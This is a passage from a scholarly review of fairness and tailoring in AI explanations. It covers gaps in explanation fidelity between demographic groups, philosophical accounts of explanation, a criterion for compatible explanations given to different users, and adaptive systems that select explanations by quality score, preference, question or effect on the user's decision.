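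Balagopalan and colleagues estimated the effect on decisions by simulating an admissions officer who uses a model's prediction and its explanation to judge whether applicants will pass the bar exam. As the gap in explanation fidelity between men and women grew, so did the gap in how often the officer decided correctly. They calculated that unequal explanations could cause over 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. The simulation's assumptions about how people respond to explanations came from studies of a different task, so real admissions officers may respond differently.

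The researchers also tried to close the gaps. For LIME, they fitted the simple model once, found the examples it got wrong, and fitted it again with more weight on those. With neural networks, this narrowed the gap on three of the four datasets but did not eliminate it. For decision trees, they repeated examples from smaller groups until all groups were equally represented. This rarely helped, and in one case it made the gap much larger.

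Making the original model fairer sometimes helped more. On the law school data, this cut the decision tree's gap from 7.4 to 0.8 points. But when the researchers brought that model close to equal pass rates for all groups, it predicted that over 99% of students would pass, and a model that almost always gives the same answer is easy to explain equally well for everyone.

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) consider more than fidelity in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*. They give the example of a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on the name of the hospital. If its explanations reveal this for men but list fever and heart rate for women, doctors will overrule the model's mistakes about men but accept those about women.

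One study compared groups by sex or race in data on German borrowers, Portuguese students and the COMPAS defendants, using six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. It measured four properties of the explanations: faithfulness, stability, repeatability and sparsity (how few features an explanation uses). Of 162 comparisons, 30 (18.5%) showed a statistically significant difference. About 8 would be expected by chance alone, so probably some of the 30, but not most, are due to chance.

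Differences in faithfulness between groups were larger and more often significant when the method explained a neural network instead of a logistic regression. This makes sense for methods that approximate a model with a straight line, since the approximation is worse where the model is more curved, and one group may have more members there. Repeatability differed significantly in only 1 of 36 comparisons. In half the cases where Dai and colleagues found a difference between groups, only one property differed, so an auditor who checks one property cannot assume that the others are equal.

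### Causes in the data and the model

These audits found gaps but did not identify their causes. To investigate the causes, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues simulated 20,000 people, changed one property of the data at a time, and measured LIME's fidelity for two groups (*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, 2024).

| What they changed | Largest gap between groups |
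|---|---|
| A feature affects the outcome differently in each group | 27.6 points |
| The training data omit part of one group's range | 4.5 points |
| One group is rare in the training data | 1.6 points |
| The model lacks a feature that affects the outcome | 1.6 points |

All of these maximums came from neural networks. Differences between the groups in how a feature relates to the outcome had by far the largest effect. For example, working longer hours might raise income much more in one group than in the other. A network can learn both patterns, but the resulting model is harder for LIME to approximate with a straight line.

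The small effect of rarity is surprising, because collecting more data on a minority is the obvious remedy. Rarity mattered more in a real dataset on incomes, where men were harder to predict. Raising men's share of the training data from 5% to 50% cut the gap for logistic regression by roughly half or more.

Mhasawade and colleagues also found that, in their simulations, including group membership in the model's input narrowed the gap in explanation quality when membership affected the outcome directly, and widened it when membership affected the outcome only through other features. Removing race or sex from the data therefore does not reliably equalize explanations.

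### Language models

Later studies moved from tabular data to text. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested six explanation methods on five small language models, mostly with pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". Of 5,040 comparisons of faithfulness, stability and complexity, 72.4% showed a significant difference between male and female sentences. The share rose to more than 80% when the researchers trained models from scratch on perfectly balanced pairs, which they took as evidence that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the gap.

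That conclusion is uncertain because these models classified sentences by gender, and a model trained on balanced data can still treat the two classes differently. For example, it could detect female words and answer "male" whenever it found none. Deleting "she" would then change the answer but deleting "he" would not, so even correct explanations would score differently. The results on COMPAS are more relevant to real decisions because gender was only one of several features. There, 63% of comparisons using two standard measures of faithfulness were significant.

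Companies can also use a language model to turn SHAP values into a readable letter, which adds another step where quality can differ. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models write such letters for 400 people who had received unfavourable decisions. In one dataset on employees, having 1 to 5 years of experience always counted in the person's favour. GPT-4o mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because limited experience sounds bad. The model made this mistake for both men and women, but 53% of the women had 1 to 5 years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. As a result, it correctly told 70% of the men whether the most important feature had helped or hurt them, but only 37% of the women.

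The two most expensive models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, made few such errors and showed no significant gaps in faithfulness, but their explanations differed between groups in other ways. Claude told 38% of non-white law school applicants and 12% of white ones that race and gender had played no part in the decision. This reassurance took up space in a letter limited to 250 words. When the prompt revealed race, non-white applicants' letters covered 14.7% of the less important features, compared with 28.0% when it didn't. Hiding race and gender mostly solved this problem but didn't fix the weaker models' errors, and GPT-4o mini invented more facts about women when it didn't know their gender.

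In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026), five language models justified decisions stated in the prompt, such as a rejected job application, for pairs of people who differed only in name or another demographic detail. The explanations differed significantly on all eight measures, including length and tone. But the test was whether the absolute difference within each pair was above zero, and any two differently worded texts would pass it. The study needed a noise floor like Patel's, for instance from comparing explanations for two names that suggest the same group.

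Veldanda also reports the direction of the differences, which is better evidence of unequal treatment. Only 4 of the 25 reported averages were significant. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men, and explanations for Muslims contained about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians. Neither this study nor the one by Van den Bulck and colleagues tested whether a language model explains its own decisions equally faithfully for different groups.

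### What should be equal

Equally good explanations could mean explanations that are equally faithful, equally stable or equally useful, and these goals can conflict. Suppose a lender scores salaried applicants with a weighted sum and self-employed applicants by the lower of two ratings. The gradient would be the same for every salaried applicant but could jump between similar self-employed applicants, as it did for min(a, b). Smoothing the gradient would make explanations for self-employed applicants more stable but less faithful to how small changes in the ratings affect the score.

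Dai and colleagues similarly point out that if a model uses more features for one group, equally short explanations leave out more for that group.

Equal fidelity is not sufficient either. Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and its explanation wrongly predicts refusal for 5 of the approved men and approval for 5 of the refused women. Fidelity is 95% for both groups, so both gaps are zero. But the explanation predicts approval rates of 55% and 45%, a difference of 10 points instead of the real 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that this distortion always equals the difference between the groups' average errors, counting wrongly predicted approvals as positive and wrongly predicted refusals as negative. An auditor looking for discrimination should compare those averages as well as the number of errors.

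Accurate explanations can also be more useful to some groups than to others. Ana could get her loan by owing 4 thousand less or by working 3 more years. If the bank's software tended to cite debt to older applicants and years of work to younger ones, every explanation could be correct, but only the older applicants could act on theirs soon. The bank could fix this by telling younger applicants how much more they would have to earn, which would be just as accurate.

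Faithfulness should come first, because people who act on a false explanation may waste their effort even if it is clear. Usefulness comes next, and the bank can often make explanations equally useful to both groups by choosing among true ones. Equal stability makes sense only where the model behaves equally smoothly for both groups. Asking people whether explanations seem fair would not settle the matter. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes research in which students judged simplified explanations fairer than complex ones even when the decisions were equally biased.

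### Making everyone's explanations equally poor

The easiest way to close a gap is to make the better explanations worse. The table compares the bank's rule with two invented alternatives.

| | Workers | Graduates | Immigrants | Average | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 97% | 90% | 60% | 94.1% | 34.1 points |
| Equally poor | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Highest minimum | 92% | 88% | 80% | 90.8% | 10.8 points |

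The second row has no gap, but the bank would misinform 341 more people than it does now, and no group would be better off. The one reasonable argument for it is that if the bank has a fixed number of loans to give, good explanations may help established workers get loans at the immigrants' expense. Even then, the bank could warn immigrants that the rule is unreliable for them, or give them a better one, without misleading anyone else.

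Balagopalan and colleagues suggest choosing the explanation model with the highest fidelity for its worst-served group, which here is the model in the third row. With that choice, 10 more immigrants get a correct explanation, but 43 fewer people in the other groups do. The trade still seems worth making, because a rule that is wrong 40% of the time is almost useless to the people who get it, while one that is wrong 8% of the time is still a good guide.

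The bank may be able to avoid this trade-off. The formula approves anyone with a debt of 10 whose income is at least 45 − 2 × years employed. That minimum is 35 for someone employed for 5 years and 43 for someone employed for 1, so a slightly longer rule that includes years employed would be exact for all of these applicants.

A shrinking gap between groups can also be hard to interpret. Veldanda measured how much an explanation changed when the model had to justify the opposite decision, and compared this between groups. Telling two models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well to everyone, reduced the difference between groups by 78% to 95%. But Veldanda acknowledges that the models may have started giving everyone equally generic explanations.

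In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) trained a hate speech detector to highlight the words that human annotators had marked, while making it harder to infer from the model's internal representation which group a post was about. Its match with the annotators was 0.63 for posts about women, the best-served group, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary version of the same model. For posts about refugees, one of the worst-served groups, the match rose from 0.56 to 0.60. The gap narrowed, and no group's score fell. However, the scores measure plausibility, so they don't show whether the explanations became more faithful.

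## What may differ between explanations given to different users

Two people can get different but equally good explanations of the same decision. The bank might write to Ana about her debt, send her financial adviser the whole calculation, and tell a regulator only that the formula ignores age. People disagree about whether a provider (the party that issues an explanation) may vary the content like this, and both sides have serious arguments.

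### One decision, one set of reasons

The argument for giving everyone the same explanation has three premises:

1. A decision has one set of causes, whoever asks about it.
2. An explanation of the decision states its causes.
3. If two explanations state different causes, at least one of them is wrong.

It is hard to deny that a decision made by software has one set of causes. Ana was refused because of her three figures, the weights and the threshold of 60, and these are the same whether she or a regulator asks. Everyone should therefore hear the same reasons.

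The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, accepts this premise for events in general. A car crash has an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver among its causes, and each of these has causes of its own. Lewis calls the complete truth about this history the "whole explanation" of the crash, although nobody could know it all. But he holds that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, so people who name different causes need not disagree. If one person blames the tyre, another the drink and a third the driver's upbringing, they can all accept the same history and differ only about which part matters for their purposes.

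The argument therefore shows only that every explanation must come from the same set of causes. The stronger conclusion would follow only if every explanation had to be complete. The bank could give a complete explanation because its formula fits on one line, but no one could give a person a complete explanation of a model with billions of numbers. People don't normally want one either. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) reviewed research from philosophy and psychology and found that people rarely expect a complete cause and instead pick one or two causes from a very large number.

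### Different questions, different answers

The opposing argument comes mainly from Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*:

1. An explanation answers a why-question.
2. A why-question asks why one thing happened instead of certain alternatives.
3. People who ask about the same decision often have different alternatives in mind, and different uses for the answer.
4. A fact that separates the decision from one alternative may not separate it from another.

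Good explanations of the same decision can therefore differ. Van Fraassen's simplest example is why Adam ate the apple. "Because he was hungry" explains why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve, but not why he chose an apple over the other fruit in the garden. Changing the alternatives can even leave a question without an answer. Suppose a mayor has paresis, a disease that follows untreated syphilis. If his mother asks why he has it and his brothers don't, the answer is his untreated syphilis. But that doesn't explain why he has it and the other members of his country club don't, if they have all had untreated syphilis too.

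What people need the answer for matters too. Van Fraassen borrows an example in which a physician attributes a road death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to faulty brakes and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. He therefore rejects the idea of one complete explanation that each person partly grasps. Even an all-knowing being's information would explain something only in relation to a particular question.

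Miller brought this view into explainable AI and emphasized that explanation is also social, because explainers consider what they think the listener already believes. Philosophers have been slower to take this social side into account. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) points out that even those who value causal knowledge for its usefulness tend to leave this social side out of their theories.

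A listener's interests cannot make a feature explain an AI decision if the feature makes no difference to the model's output. Without some such limit, anything the listener found relevant could count as an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes a version of this objection by Kitcher and Salmon, who argued that nothing in van Fraassen's theory prevents someone from explaining the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. The encyclopedia replies on his behalf that accepted science rules this out, but that limit is less clear than the one the model sets for AI decisions.

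The encyclopedia also separates two claims. Nearly everyone accepts that people's interests affect which question they ask, but it is controversial whether interests still affect which answers are correct once the question is fully specified. Tailored explanations of AI decisions depend only on the first claim, because the recipient's question affects which true answer is worth giving, while the model determines which answers are true.

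### Ana and two comparison applicants

Suppose the bank accepts Dora, who has an income of 32, a debt of 4 and 4 years in work. Her score is 64 − 12 + 16 = 68. The table shows how many points each feature contributes to the difference between Ana's score of 48 and the score of the person the bank compares her with.

| Ana compared with | Income | Debt | Years employed | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
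| the average applicant, who scores 70 | −20 | −6 | +4 | −22 |
| Dora, who scores 68 | −4 | −24 | +8 | −20 |

If Ana asks why she scored lower than most people, the main reason is her income. If she asks why Dora got a loan and she didn't, the main reason is her debt. Both answers are correct, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same numbers.

If the bank tells Ana that her debt was the main reason and tells her adviser that it was her income, without stating the comparison behind each answer, they will reasonably conclude that one statement is false. "The main reason" has no definite meaning in this case without a comparison. The bank could also compare Ana with someone who has the same income and debt but 12 years in work, and then her short employment would be the only reason.

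Ana's three counterfactuals don't depend on the comparison, but van Fraassen points out that explanations like these cannot simply be added together. The town planner asks what would have happened with the same car on a different road, while the mechanic asks about a different car on the same road. Each of Ana's options likewise assumes that her other figures stay fixed. If she reads in one letter that she should earn 6 thousand more and in another that she should owe 4 thousand less, she might think she has to do both, which would give her 72 points, when earning 3 thousand more and owing 2 thousand less would be enough.

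A provider should not accept the premise of every question. If Ana asks why the bank counted her age against her, the correct answer is that it didn't. If she asks why a neighbour with identical figures got a loan, the formula can't explain the difference, because it gives identical figures the same result. Either the neighbour's figures were different or someone overrode the formula.

### Four levels of variation

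Explanations can differ in ways that range from harmless to dishonest.

| What varies | Two explanations of Ana's refusal | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and order | "Your income and debt counted against you" and "Your debt and income counted against you" | Ana takes the order for a ranking |
| Amount of detail | "You were 12 points short" and the full calculation | The short version omits something she needs |
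| Which true reasons the provider selects | Ana hears about her debt, and her adviser hears about her income | Each takes the reason given for the only one |
| Weights | Her debt cost 6 points compared with the average applicant, and her debt cost 15 points compared with the same applicant | At least one number is false |

The right amount of detail depends on what the recipient knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of using the equations of general relativity to explain why the sun bends starlight, which may enlighten a physicist but will be unintelligible to most other people. Lewis suggests judging how much an explanation contains by the possibilities it rules out. Even the bank's standard refusal sentence rules out the possibility that the bank lost the application. When two explanations answer the same question in different amounts of detail, the longer one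 should imply the shorter one. Ana's full calculation meets this condition because it implies the shorter explanation, that she was 12 points short.

The facts selected for a user can include facts about what did not matter. Lewis counts saying that a suspicious event was only a coincidence as explanatory, because it rules out a plot. Similarly, the fact that the bank ignores age is true for every applicant but most useful to someone who suspects discrimination.

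A change in the numbers is a fault only if the question stays the same, and the question changed when the bank compared Ana with Dora.

### A criterion for compatible explanations

These distinctions suggest a test. Explanations that a provider gives to different people are compatible if

1. they can all be true of the same model and the same decision, and
2. none of them leads its recipient to a false belief about that decision.

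Requiring that explanations given to different users all be true together keeps what is right in the argument for one set of reasons. Explanations also must not create false beliefs, because each has to work for a particular listener, who will draw conclusions from what the provider includes and leaves out.

Joint truth has to hold for the whole set of explanations, and checking them in pairs is not enough. Suppose the bank makes these statements about Ana's refusal to three different people:

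- An income 6 thousand higher would have been enough.
- Each extra thousand of income adds exactly 1 point.
- Ana was 12 points short.

Any two of these could be true together, but not all three, because 6 thousand at 1 point per thousand would add only 6 of the 12 points she needs. The recipients could discover the problem only if all three compared what they were told.

Explanations can also mislead even when all of them are true. Suppose the bank writes to Ana, "We took your time in work into account when we refused your application." This is true and contradicts nothing the bank has told anyone else. But Ana will probably conclude that her 6 years counted against her, when they put her 4 points ahead of the average applicant.

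No provider can prevent every mistaken inference, so the ban on false beliefs should cover only the conclusions that people in the recipient's position would ordinarily draw. Finding out what those are requires testing explanations on people. The ban is also only a minimum requirement, because it allows explanations that leave people uninformed. The bank could satisfy it by sending everyone the standard refusal sentence.

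### Hard cases

Suppose the bank tells Ana only that her debt counted against her. This leaves out her income, which also lowered her score, but the omission is unlikely to mislead her. She will probably infer that owing less would help, which is correct, since paying off 4 thousand is enough to get her the loan.

The same sentence would mislead Omar, who has an income of 20, a debt of 12 and 4 years in work. He scores 40 − 36 + 16 = 20. His debt also lowers his score by 6 points compared with the average applicant's debt, so the sentence is also true of him. But if he paid off all his debt, he would still score only 56. The bank would have to add that a smaller debt would not be enough on its own. A provider therefore cannot approve a partial explanation once and send it to everyone.

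Simplifying an explanation can also make it false. Suppose Ana's young son asks why the bank refused her. She could answer, "The bank wanted me to earn a bit more or owe a bit less." This omits the weights and her years in work, but both suggestions are correct. "The bank doesn't lend to people who owe money" is just as simple but false, because the bank lent to Dora, who owes 4 thousand.

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, recount a distinction between functional and structural understanding. Someone with a functional understanding of a light knows that the switch turns it on, while someone with a structural understanding also knows about the circuit and the current. A child can have a correct functional understanding of a loan refusal without any structural understanding. Sokol and Flach also note that their own account of the light bulb contains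 simplifications, so a criterion that banned every approximation would ban nearly all explanations. An approximation seems acceptable if the provider presents it as one and it gives the right answer wherever the recipient is likely to use it. By that standard, the bank can give Ana's son a much rougher explanation than it gives Ana, who may spend a year acting on what it tells her.

People can also compare the explanations they receive. Suppose a medical model adds up points for the risk of heart disease and recommends a drug to anyone with more than 20. A patient has 12 points for age, 7 for smoking and 4 for cholesterol, for a total of 23. His doctor's screen lists age first because it contributes the most points. His leaflet mentions only smoking, because he cannot change his age and stopping smoking would bring him down to 16. If the leaflet calls smoking the largest factor he can change,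 the doctor's screen will give him new information without contradicting the leaflet, but if it calls smoking the main reason for the recommendation, he will learn from the screen that this was wrong.

To check compliance with the ban on false beliefs, the provider can compare the explanations and ask whether any recipient would have to abandon a belief about the decision after reading the others. This check will miss a false belief that all the recipients share. If the model also used the patient's postcode and neither explanation mentioned it, the doctor and the patient could not discover this by comparing their explanations.

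### Whether people differ enough to justify tailoring

Tailoring explanations to individuals is worthwhile only if different people need different things from them. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, doubt that personal characteristics matter much. They gave 149 people 20 minutes to check the output of a program that flags toxic internet comments. For each comment, LIME supplied the ten most important words and their weights. Afterwards, they tested the participants on how the system worked, with answers scored out of 15.

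The researchers compared the results with age, gender, previous experience of AI and five personality traits. None of these was related to how much people engaged with the explanations. Only age and openness, a trait that includes curiosity about new ideas, predicted actual understanding, and the effects were small. A person 20 years older scored about 1 mark lower on average, and age and the five personality traits together accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. More open people also scored lower, but Nimmo and colleagues warn that their short questionnaire measures openness poorly.

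Everyone in the study received the same kind of explanation, which limits what it can show about tailoring. Suppose two groups of readers would both average 10 marks with LIME, but with counterfactuals one would average 13 and the other 7. The study would find no difference between the groups, although each would do best with a different explanation. Conversely, older people might score 1 mark lower with every kind of explanation, so age would affect scores but tailoring would not help. Most participants were also inexperienced with AI, so the results provide little evidence about how experts' needs differ from the public's.

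In *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*, Conati, Verbert and colleagues describe two studies that come closer to testing the point, because they compared people's results with and without explanations. In a study of 71 people using a music recommender, those who don't much enjoy effortful thinking were more confident in their playlists when the system explained its suggestions. The other study used a program that gives students hints while they learn an algorithm. Explaining the hints improved learning among less conscientious students but reduced it among more conscientious ones. It also made good readers less confused and weaker readers more confused.

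These reversals are the kind of evidence needed to justify tailoring, since no single policy suits both groups. But the tutoring study tested 11 traits against several outcomes, so some differences may have arisen by chance. Neither study tested a tailored system. Conati and colleagues suggest, for example, replacing some text with figures for weaker readers, but those readers might find the figures just as confusing.

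Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, gave each of 698 people one of six written scenarios, which covered a loan, a medical diagnosis, a delayed journey and film recommendations. Each person ranked six explanations of the decision. A complete list of the factors ranked best overall, which doesn't fit the view that people prefer short explanations built around a contrast. But in the loan scenario, where the bank had refused the applicant, people preferred a counterfactual and a comparison with someone the bank had accepted. For the delayed journey, a comparison with the person's usual trip ranked about as high as the complete list.

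People within a scenario disagreed too. In their comments, 17 participants liked comparisons with similar people, 14 disliked any comparison with others, and 13 wanted no comparisons at all. But much of the influence of personal traits that Ahn and colleagues report was indirect and weak. In their statistical model, men were slightly more likely to have a rational decision-making style (a coefficient of 0.19), people with that style felt slightly more able to assess the decision (0.07), and that feeling was slightly related to how understandable they found the counterfactual (0.09, ignoring its sign). Multiplying these coefficients gives an indirect effect of about 0.001, so this route gives almost no reason to choose an explanation based on a customer's sex.

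The study measured which explanations people preferred, and preference is a poor guide to what informs them. In their comments, 135 participants judged explanations by whether they mentioned factors the participants already considered important or unnecessary. In the loan scenario, many were confident that income or employment must have been decisive. Giving people the explanations they like could leave a mistaken belief about the model uncorrected, as could letting them choose between explanation methods by intuition.

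This evidence supports tailoring explanations to a person's question or situation more strongly than tailoring them to personality. Ahn and colleagues found the clearest differences between the loan scenario and the others, and Nimmo and colleagues suggest studying broad groups such as data scientists, domain experts and regulators before individual traits. A person's question is also much easier to find out than a personality trait. The bank can ask Ana whether she wants to know how she compares with other applicants, what she would have to change, or whether it used her age.

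## Methods that choose the explanation by input, user or situation

A clerk could ask Ana which question she wants answered, but a bank with a million customers would probably leave the choice to software. Researchers have built several adaptive explanation methods, which automatically choose the technique, content or wording of an explanation. These methods differ mainly in what they try to improve.

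| What the system tries to improve | What it has to know | What it might do for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the quality of the explanation | the model and her application | use LIME or SHAP, whichever scores better on her case |
| Her liking for the explanation and her performance with it | her feedback and past mistakes | show her a chart because she likes charts, unless she tends to misread them |
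| The fit between question and answer | her question | search for a counterfactual because she asked what to change |
| How sensibly she relies on the AI | her trust in it | give reasons to doubt its advice if she trusts it too much |
| How closely her decision matches the AI's | her likely reaction to each explanation | mention only the facts that would lead her to accept a smaller loan |

### Choosing by a quality score

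*ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez et al., 2025) describes a system that runs LIME, SHAP and Anchor on every case. Anchor returns a short rule that is enough to secure the model's prediction. The system picks one of the three methods based on their scores, and a language model then writes up the result for an engineer, a subject expert or a layperson.

The researchers scored the three methods on 100 cases from each of two medical datasets, one on heart disease and one on thyroid cancer recurrence. The table gives the average scores, and lower is better on every measure. Infidelity is the error in predicting the effect of changes to the input, the Lipschitz estimate measures instability, and the last measure is roughly the number of features needed for an explanation.

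| | LIME | SHAP | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, heart disease | 0.30 | 0.36 | not defined |
| Infidelity, thyroid cancer | 0.08 | 0.23 | not defined |
| Lipschitz estimate, heart disease | 0.16 | 1.76 | 0.88 |
| Lipschitz estimate, thyroid cancer | 1.65 | 1.97 | 1.49 |
| Features needed, heart disease | 4.2 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Features needed, thyroid cancer | 5.2 | 7.6 | 4.5 |

Corrales and colleagues conclude that LIME best balances fidelity and stability, although Anchor was more stable on the thyroid data. On the heart disease data, the average infidelity of LIME and SHAP differed by 0.06, while individual patients' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.4. The averages are therefore a poor guide to which method suits a particular patient, which is an argument for choosing the method case by case.

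That argument works only if the scores are comparable between methods. Anchor has no infidelity score, so infidelity cannot help to choose between Anchor and the other two. It can also favour LIME over SHAP for the wrong reason. *Why Should I Choose You?* (2022), which describes an earlier system for selecting explanation methods, calculates infidelity by making small random changes to the input and multiplying each change by the feature's number in the explanation to predict how the output will change. If Ana's income rises by 1, her score rises by 2. LIME's weight of 2 predicts this exactly, but multiplying the change by her SHAP value predicts a fall of 20. The squared error for SHAP is 22², or 484, even though the SHAP value correctly shows how she differs from the average applicant. A system that used infidelity would explain all the bank's decisions with LIME, even to customers who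 had asked for that comparison.

Different measures of faithfulness can also disagree about which method is best. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that someone who relies on a poor measure may unknowingly select a less faithful explanation. Automating the selection with such a measure would repeat that mistake for every customer.

ProfileXAI's satisfaction ratings add little evidence, because a language model simulating a reader filled in the questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model rated SHAP 3.9 and both LIME and Anchor 3.7 for heart disease. For thyroid cancer, it rated SHAP 4.1, LIME 3.9 and Anchor 3.8. Corrales and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

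### Choosing by preference and performance

People do not always perform best with the explanations they like, so a system that learns from its users has to decide whether to prioritize preference or performance. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, tried to balance the two in a driving simulator. Participants directed a car through an unfamiliar city. At each junction, an assistant suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a picture with highlighted regions or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and participants had learned to recognize the signs of a wrong one, such as an explanation that mentioned the weather.

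In a first study with 30 people, sentences were the most popular form of explanation, and people accepted bad advice less often with them than with pictures. Decision trees were the least popular, but people were least likely to make two mistakes in a row when using them. People who preferred a particular form did not perform better with it.

The adaptive version draws the form of each explanation at random, with probabilities that it updates for each driver:

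probability of a form = λ × preference probability + (1 − λ) × performance probability

Negative feedback lowers a form's preference probability, and wrong turns lower its performance probability. A neural network predicts the driver's next turn, and λ is high when it predicts the correct one. Suppose a driver's preference probability for pictures is 0.7 but the performance probability is only 0.1. If the network gives the correct turn a probability of 80%, λ is 0.8 and the chance of showing a picture is 0.58. If it gives a particular wrong turn a probability of 80%, λ is 0.2 and the chance falls to 0.22.

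In a second study, 60 people each used the balanced version and one of four alternatives. They accepted bad advice less often with the balanced version than with a version that chose the form at random or by preference alone. It did not differ significantly from a version that chose by performance alone, or from one that always used sentences.

Silva and colleagues infer that balancing is no worse than the best fixed form and saves designers the preliminary study needed to find that form. The evidence for both claims is weak. The study divided 60 people among four comparisons, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers trained the network partly on data from their preliminary study, so they still relied on one. The system also has to know the right turn to set λ, and an assistant with that knowledge could avoid giving bad advice.

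### Choosing by the user's question

Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that people often get the wrong kind of explanation because the software expects someone to choose a technique:

1. Different techniques answer different questions, so only some of them can resolve a given person's uncertainty.
2. People express their uncertainty in ordinary language, but conventional explanation software needs a choice of technique.
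3. Designers cannot assume that people know how to translate one into the other.
4. People will therefore sometimes end up with a technique that cannot answer their question.

In their notation, a user's state ω consists of the input, the model's output and the gap in the user's understanding, including the reason for wanting to fill it. E*(ω) is the set of techniques that would fill the gap. The selection problem occurs when the chosen technique ê is outside this set:

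ê ∉ E*(ω)

If Ana wants to know what to change and clicks on "feature importance", she may learn that her income accounts for −20 points. This is true, but she won't learn from it that earning 6 thousand more would be enough.

The first two steps seem right. Vlases and Morrison offer only indirect evidence for the third, such as reports that people found some question types hard to tell apart, and they call for studies of how often users choose badly.

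Vlases and Morrison propose using a language model to match each user's question to an explanation technique. In their medical-imaging example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the question, identifies its type and calls one of four techniques. Users who already know which technique they want can select it directly. Vlases and Morrison have not tested the design on users or compared it with a menu of techniques.

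Software that chooses an explanation technique from a question's wording alone would make mistakes even if it classified every question correctly. Suppose Ana and Omar both ask, "Why was I refused?" Ana plans to apply again, so she needs a counterfactual. Omar suspects that the bank favours other people, so he needs a comparison with someone it accepted. If the software always uses the same technique for the same words, one of them won't get the explanation they need. Vlases and Morrison recognize that two people can ask the same question for different reasons, and suggest that the system could ask about the user's goal before choosing.

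The system could also send two versions of the same question to different explanation techniques. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) tests for a similar problem in systems that distribute questions among several language models. It alters each question with typing errors, synonyms, changes of syntax, full paraphrases or irrelevant additions, and measures how often the altered versions go to the same model. The same test would suit explanation software, since misspelling "refused" should not change the explanation Ana receives.

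### Choosing by the effect on the user's decision

Explanations can also be used to change how people respond to an AI's advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), laypeople answered 30 science questions in a row and doctors made 30 diagnoses in a row. For each problem, they answered alone, saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

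The adaptive assistant gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons to doubt that answer when trust was above 8. When trust was low, the supporting reasons reduced wrongful rejections by 13% to 31%, depending on the task, and raised accuracy by 10% to 19%. When trust was high, the reasons for doubt reduced wrongful acceptances by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%.

These results are good evidence for adapting explanations because Srinivasan and Thomason also tested assistants that gave the same kind of reasons every time. Those assistants did not bring similar gains, and constant supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate. Each group had only 20 to 30 people, but the benefit appeared again when a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the advice. When trust was low or high, people were 67.8% accurate with the adaptive version and 58.4% accurate without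 it.

The method depends on asking people how much they trust the assistant. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the interaction instead, but on new data none had a correlation above about 0.51 with the reported ratings. Part of the benefit may come from making people stop and think, since a ten-second pause with no explanation also reduced wrongful acceptances at moments of high trust.

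Better decisions do not show that the explanations were faithful. In the main experiments, a program acting as the assistant gave the right answer with a set probability, and GPT-4o had written reasons for every possible answer in advance. These reasons could not describe how the assistant reached its answer, because the answer came from a random draw. People benefited from well-timed arguments about the question without learning anything about how a model works.

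X-Selector, the system in *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024), predicts what the user will do after seeing each possible explanation. The researchers tested it in a stock-trading game. Players started with three million yen and traded shares in one Japanese company for 60 virtual days. Each day, they entered a first order, saw an AI's price forecast with explanations, and entered a final order.

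X-Selector had nine explanations available each day. Each of the three possible forecasts (a rise of more than 2%, a fall of more than 2%, or something in between) came with one heatmap of the price chart and two sentences. X-Selector could show or hide each explanation, so it had 2⁹, or 512, combinations to choose from.

The user model is a neural network that estimates P(d | c, x), the probability that the player will make decision d after seeing the combination x. The context c consists of the day, the forecast, the player's gains or losses so far and the first order. A second program, trained to make money from the forecasts, works out the order that the AI would recommend. X-Selector then shows the combination that minimizes

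| expected decision of the player, given c and x − expected decision of the AI, given c |

Suppose the AI would buy 300 shares. If the user model predicts that the player will buy 100 after seeing no explanations, 180 after seeing all nine and 290 after seeing one heatmap, X-Selector ranks the heatmap highest of the three. Players never saw the order the system was guiding them towards. When Fukuchi and Yamada tested the user model on data not used to train it, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with what players did.

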